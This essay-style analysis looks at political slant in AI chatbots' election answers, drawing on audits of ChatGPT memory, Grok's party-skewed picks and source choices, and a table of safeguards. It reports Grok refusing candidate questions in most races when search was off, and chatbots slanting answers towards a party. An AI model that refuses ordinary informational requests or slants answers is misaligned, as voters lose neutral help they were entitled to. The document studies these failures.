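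*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), a Princeton audit, measured how much ChatGPT tailors its election answers to users who haven't asked it to. In the last days before the midterms, 160 people in five states with close Senate races installed a browser extension that asked election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT's answers vary even when the setting stays the same, and the repeats let the researchers subtract that variation. Two AI models from different companies then rated every answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans), with no information about which setting had produced it.

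With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. The effect is small, with memory making an overall difference of about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, and the analysis is preliminary. ChatGPT endorsed someone in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The shift seems to have come from emphasis, since the sources and tone hardly changed. OpenAI says its settings for tone and instructions "don't change the facts", but a change in emphasis can make an answer favour one party even when the facts stay the same.

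Turning memory off is therefore a modest safeguard against narrowing, but it may also expose the user to the default slant. In one of the audit's examples, a Republican in Ohio got an answer rated −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on. Memory had moved the answer towards that user's side, which happened to bring it to the middle. For a Democrat in Michigan, turning memory on moved the rating from 0 to −3.

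Feed settings offer limited protection. X's users can choose the chronological feed, but in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, switching to it didn't measurably change people's opinions. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer a version of their recommender systems that doesn't rely on profiling, but it is unclear whether an AI assistant's written answer counts as a recommendation.

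User settings affect only the material the operator allows, and they help only people who use them. They can also make a feed narrower. Someone who hides all posts about politics can narrow their feed faster than an algorithm would. A setting that reserved a few places in every feed for posts unrelated to the user's history would do more to prevent narrowing, and it would work best as the default.

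### A minimum range of sources

A law or company rule could require an assistant to draw on a minimum number of separately owned outlets. For example, it could bar any owner from supplying more than 20% of an assistant's news citations in a month, a limit that is easy to check. The concentration score by owner (HHI, the sum of the squared percentage shares) then couldn't exceed 5 × 20² = 2,000, whereas an assistant that takes 60% of its citations from one owner scores at least 60² = 3,600.

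A rule that counts the outlets an assistant cites would catch an owner who restricted it to friendly ones, and it would limit narrowing if it applied to each user's citations as well as the total. But five outlets can share the same outlook, and counting them doesn't show how the assistant uses them. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that in Convovo's test, Grok used nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia and OpenSecrets. A Christian conservative voter guide also appeared in 39% of its answers, and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, appeared in 23%. These sources look varied, but Grok nearly always chose the Republican. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes two researchers who make a similar complaint in Politico Magazine, that chatbots pass on partisan talking points in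 what look like neutral summaries.

Searching may affect the choice. In one follow-up that 林 describes, Convovo turned search off and gave the models the candidates' names and parties. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Because both the search setting and the question changed, this result can't show which change made Grok refuse so much more often. Convovo also asked the original question with search off. Comparing those answers with the first test's would isolate the effect of search.

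The best experimental evidence concerns assistants with fewer sources. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a voter guide that used only Ballotpedia's nonpartisan data. Among 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, those who used it rated it accurate and unbiased, and reported less hostility to the other party than people who used their preferred source of election information. Ash, Galletta and Opocher's *BallotBot* describes a chatbot that was given California's official guide to its 2024 ballot measures. Voters who used it answered in-depth questions better than those who read a digital version of the guide. On questions with official answers, one careful source can evidently work better than a wide range of poor ones. A range of sources is worth more in a dispute about rents, which has no official guide.

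### Does a second assistant help?

An operator could use separate models for its feed, its ads and its assistant, so that a slant in one doesn't automatically reach the others. X mostly worked this way before it began using Grok's labels. This separation helps, but the owner can still give every model the same instructions, and models trained on similar material may share a slant even without them. A second assistant from another company has a different owner but may also have been trained on similar material.

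A simple model shows how much this matters. Give each selector a slant on every topic, with numbers below zero for left and above zero for right. Assume that each selector's slants average zero and have a standard deviation of s, and that any two selectors' slants have a correlation of r. A person who gives n selectors equal weight gets the average of their slants. The variance of the sum is ns² from the selectors themselves plus n(n − 1)rs² from the pairs. Dividing by n² and taking the square root gives

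Standard deviation of the average = s × √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n).

| Selectors | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00s | 1.00s | 1.00s |
| 2 | 0.71s | 0.87s | 0.95s |
| 5 | 0.45s | 0.77s | 0.92s |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.71s | 0.89s |

Using five independent selectors instead of one reduces the typical slant by more than half. If the selectors' slants have a correlation of 0.8, using five reduces it by only 8%, and no number of additional selectors would reduce it by more than about 11%.

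People may get more from comparing two assistants' answers than from averaging them, because a gap between the answers is a warning. If each answer has standard deviation s and the two have correlation r, the gap has a standard deviation of s × √(2(1 − r)), which is 1.41s at r = 0 and 0.63s at r = 0.8. Correlated assistants therefore also give weaker warnings.

All this is illustrative. Real slants needn't average zero, and if every assistant leans left by the same amount, averaging doesn't reduce that lean. People who use each assistant for different tasks don't average the slants at all. The value of r also has to be measured, and nobody seems to have done that for political slant across everyday questions.

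The closest measurements are of models' mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 forecasting questions. Those figures can't go straight into the formula, because forecasters who predict the same event share its outcome, so a surprise makes them all wrong in the same direction. Two people who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors and no bias in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on one set of tests and 60% on another, about double the baselines or more. The more accurate models were more alike. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that such findings can change drastically with the baseline and the models included.

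The value of r also depends on the failure. It should be close to zero between companies for a slant that an owner orders, but it could be high for one that models pick up from the same text. Some pairs of models do differ. Convovo's two models agreed in fewer than 10% of nearly 500 races, and anyone who had seen both recommendations would have known that something was wrong.

### Audits from outside

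Most of these safeguards depend on someone checking them. In the usual audit, researchers set up test accounts with different histories, ask the same questions from each and compare the results. Because they control the histories, they can tell what caused a difference. But an invented account has little history, and an operator might recognise it and treat it differently.

The Princeton team avoided both problems by using real people's accounts, which limited it to a small sample. Most audits of chatbots' political answers send questions through the developer's API, which has no memory of the user and often uses different instructions from the app. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) instead tested the default consumer models of six developers, with 15 ordinary voter questions and five hostile ones for each state, and recorded the types of source the models cited.

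A one-time audit can also be out of date before it is published, because the product can change during testing. While States United, a group that works on elections, was testing how AI systems answer voters, Google's AI stopped writing summaries for some questions and began giving lists of links. States United's *AI and Elections* dates the change to about 2 February 2026 and notes that it affected some topics more than others.

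Even a perfect audit of this kind covers only the assistant's output. Researchers need the operator's data to learn which articles an assistant considered and dropped, or what its owner told it. They may soon get some of that data in Europe, because on 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing the risks that its service and algorithms create for fundamental rights and elections.

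*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that OpenAI should assess how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers, because the Digital Services Act lists harm to media pluralism among the risks it covers. Independent auditors will check OpenAI's compliance, and the company must publish a repository of its ads. Approved researchers can request internal data. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is already using that right to study whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites. Other researchers have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on the service, which may not be much when most answers are private.

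It is unclear whether the duties cover all of ChatGPT. The Commission based the designation on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" that OpenAI must assess too. The Act requires a separate assessment of each designated service, so the combined effect of a company's feed, ads and assistant could go unassessed. The Act also requires companies to look for risks and reduce them, but it doesn't set a minimum level of variety that an assistant must provide.

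### Matching safeguards to failures

The ratings below are judgements, and several are based on how a safeguard should work because nobody has tested it in use. Each rating applies only if the safeguard is in force and someone checks it.

| Safeguard | Owner's deliberate bias | Unintended shared slant | Paid influence | Narrowing by the user's past choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published values | Partly: makes quiet changes riskier | Little | Partly, if they cover payments | Little |
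| Even-handedness tests | Partly: catch crude changes | Partly, with human graders | Little | Only in accounts with a history |
| Showing the range of reasonable views | Partly: the owner may define "reasonable" | Good | Little | Good |
| Adopting a view on request | Partly | Only if the user suspects a slant | Little | Can make it worse |
| Matching a population's views | Partly | Good, if the survey is sound | Little | Good in feeds, weak in single answers |
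| User-controlled ranking and memory | Little | Little | Little | Partly: helps those who use it |
| Minimum range of sources | Partly | Partly: outlets may share an outlook | Partly: limits favoured partners | Partly, if it applies per user |
| Separate models for each function | Little: one owner instructs them all | Depends on r | Partly, if ad data stays out | Partly, if histories stay apart |
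| Second assistant from another company | Good | Depends on r | Good, unless both have the same sponsor | Partly: starts without a history |
| Outside audits and data access | Good | Good at finding it | Partly: needs internal records | Good, with real accounts |
| Media plurality duties | Partly: most apply only to mergers | Little, unless they cover the answer's content | Little | Little |
| Competition remedies | Partly: make it easier to leave | Little | Partly | Little |
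| Duty of loyalty to the user | Good | Little | Good | Partly |
| Ban on paid influence over answers | Little | Little | Good, if auditors can detect breaches | Little |
| Ad labels | Little | Little | Partly: weak inside an answer | Little |
| Limits on using conversations for ads | Little | Little | Partly: don't cover promotion in answers | Partly: only for ads |
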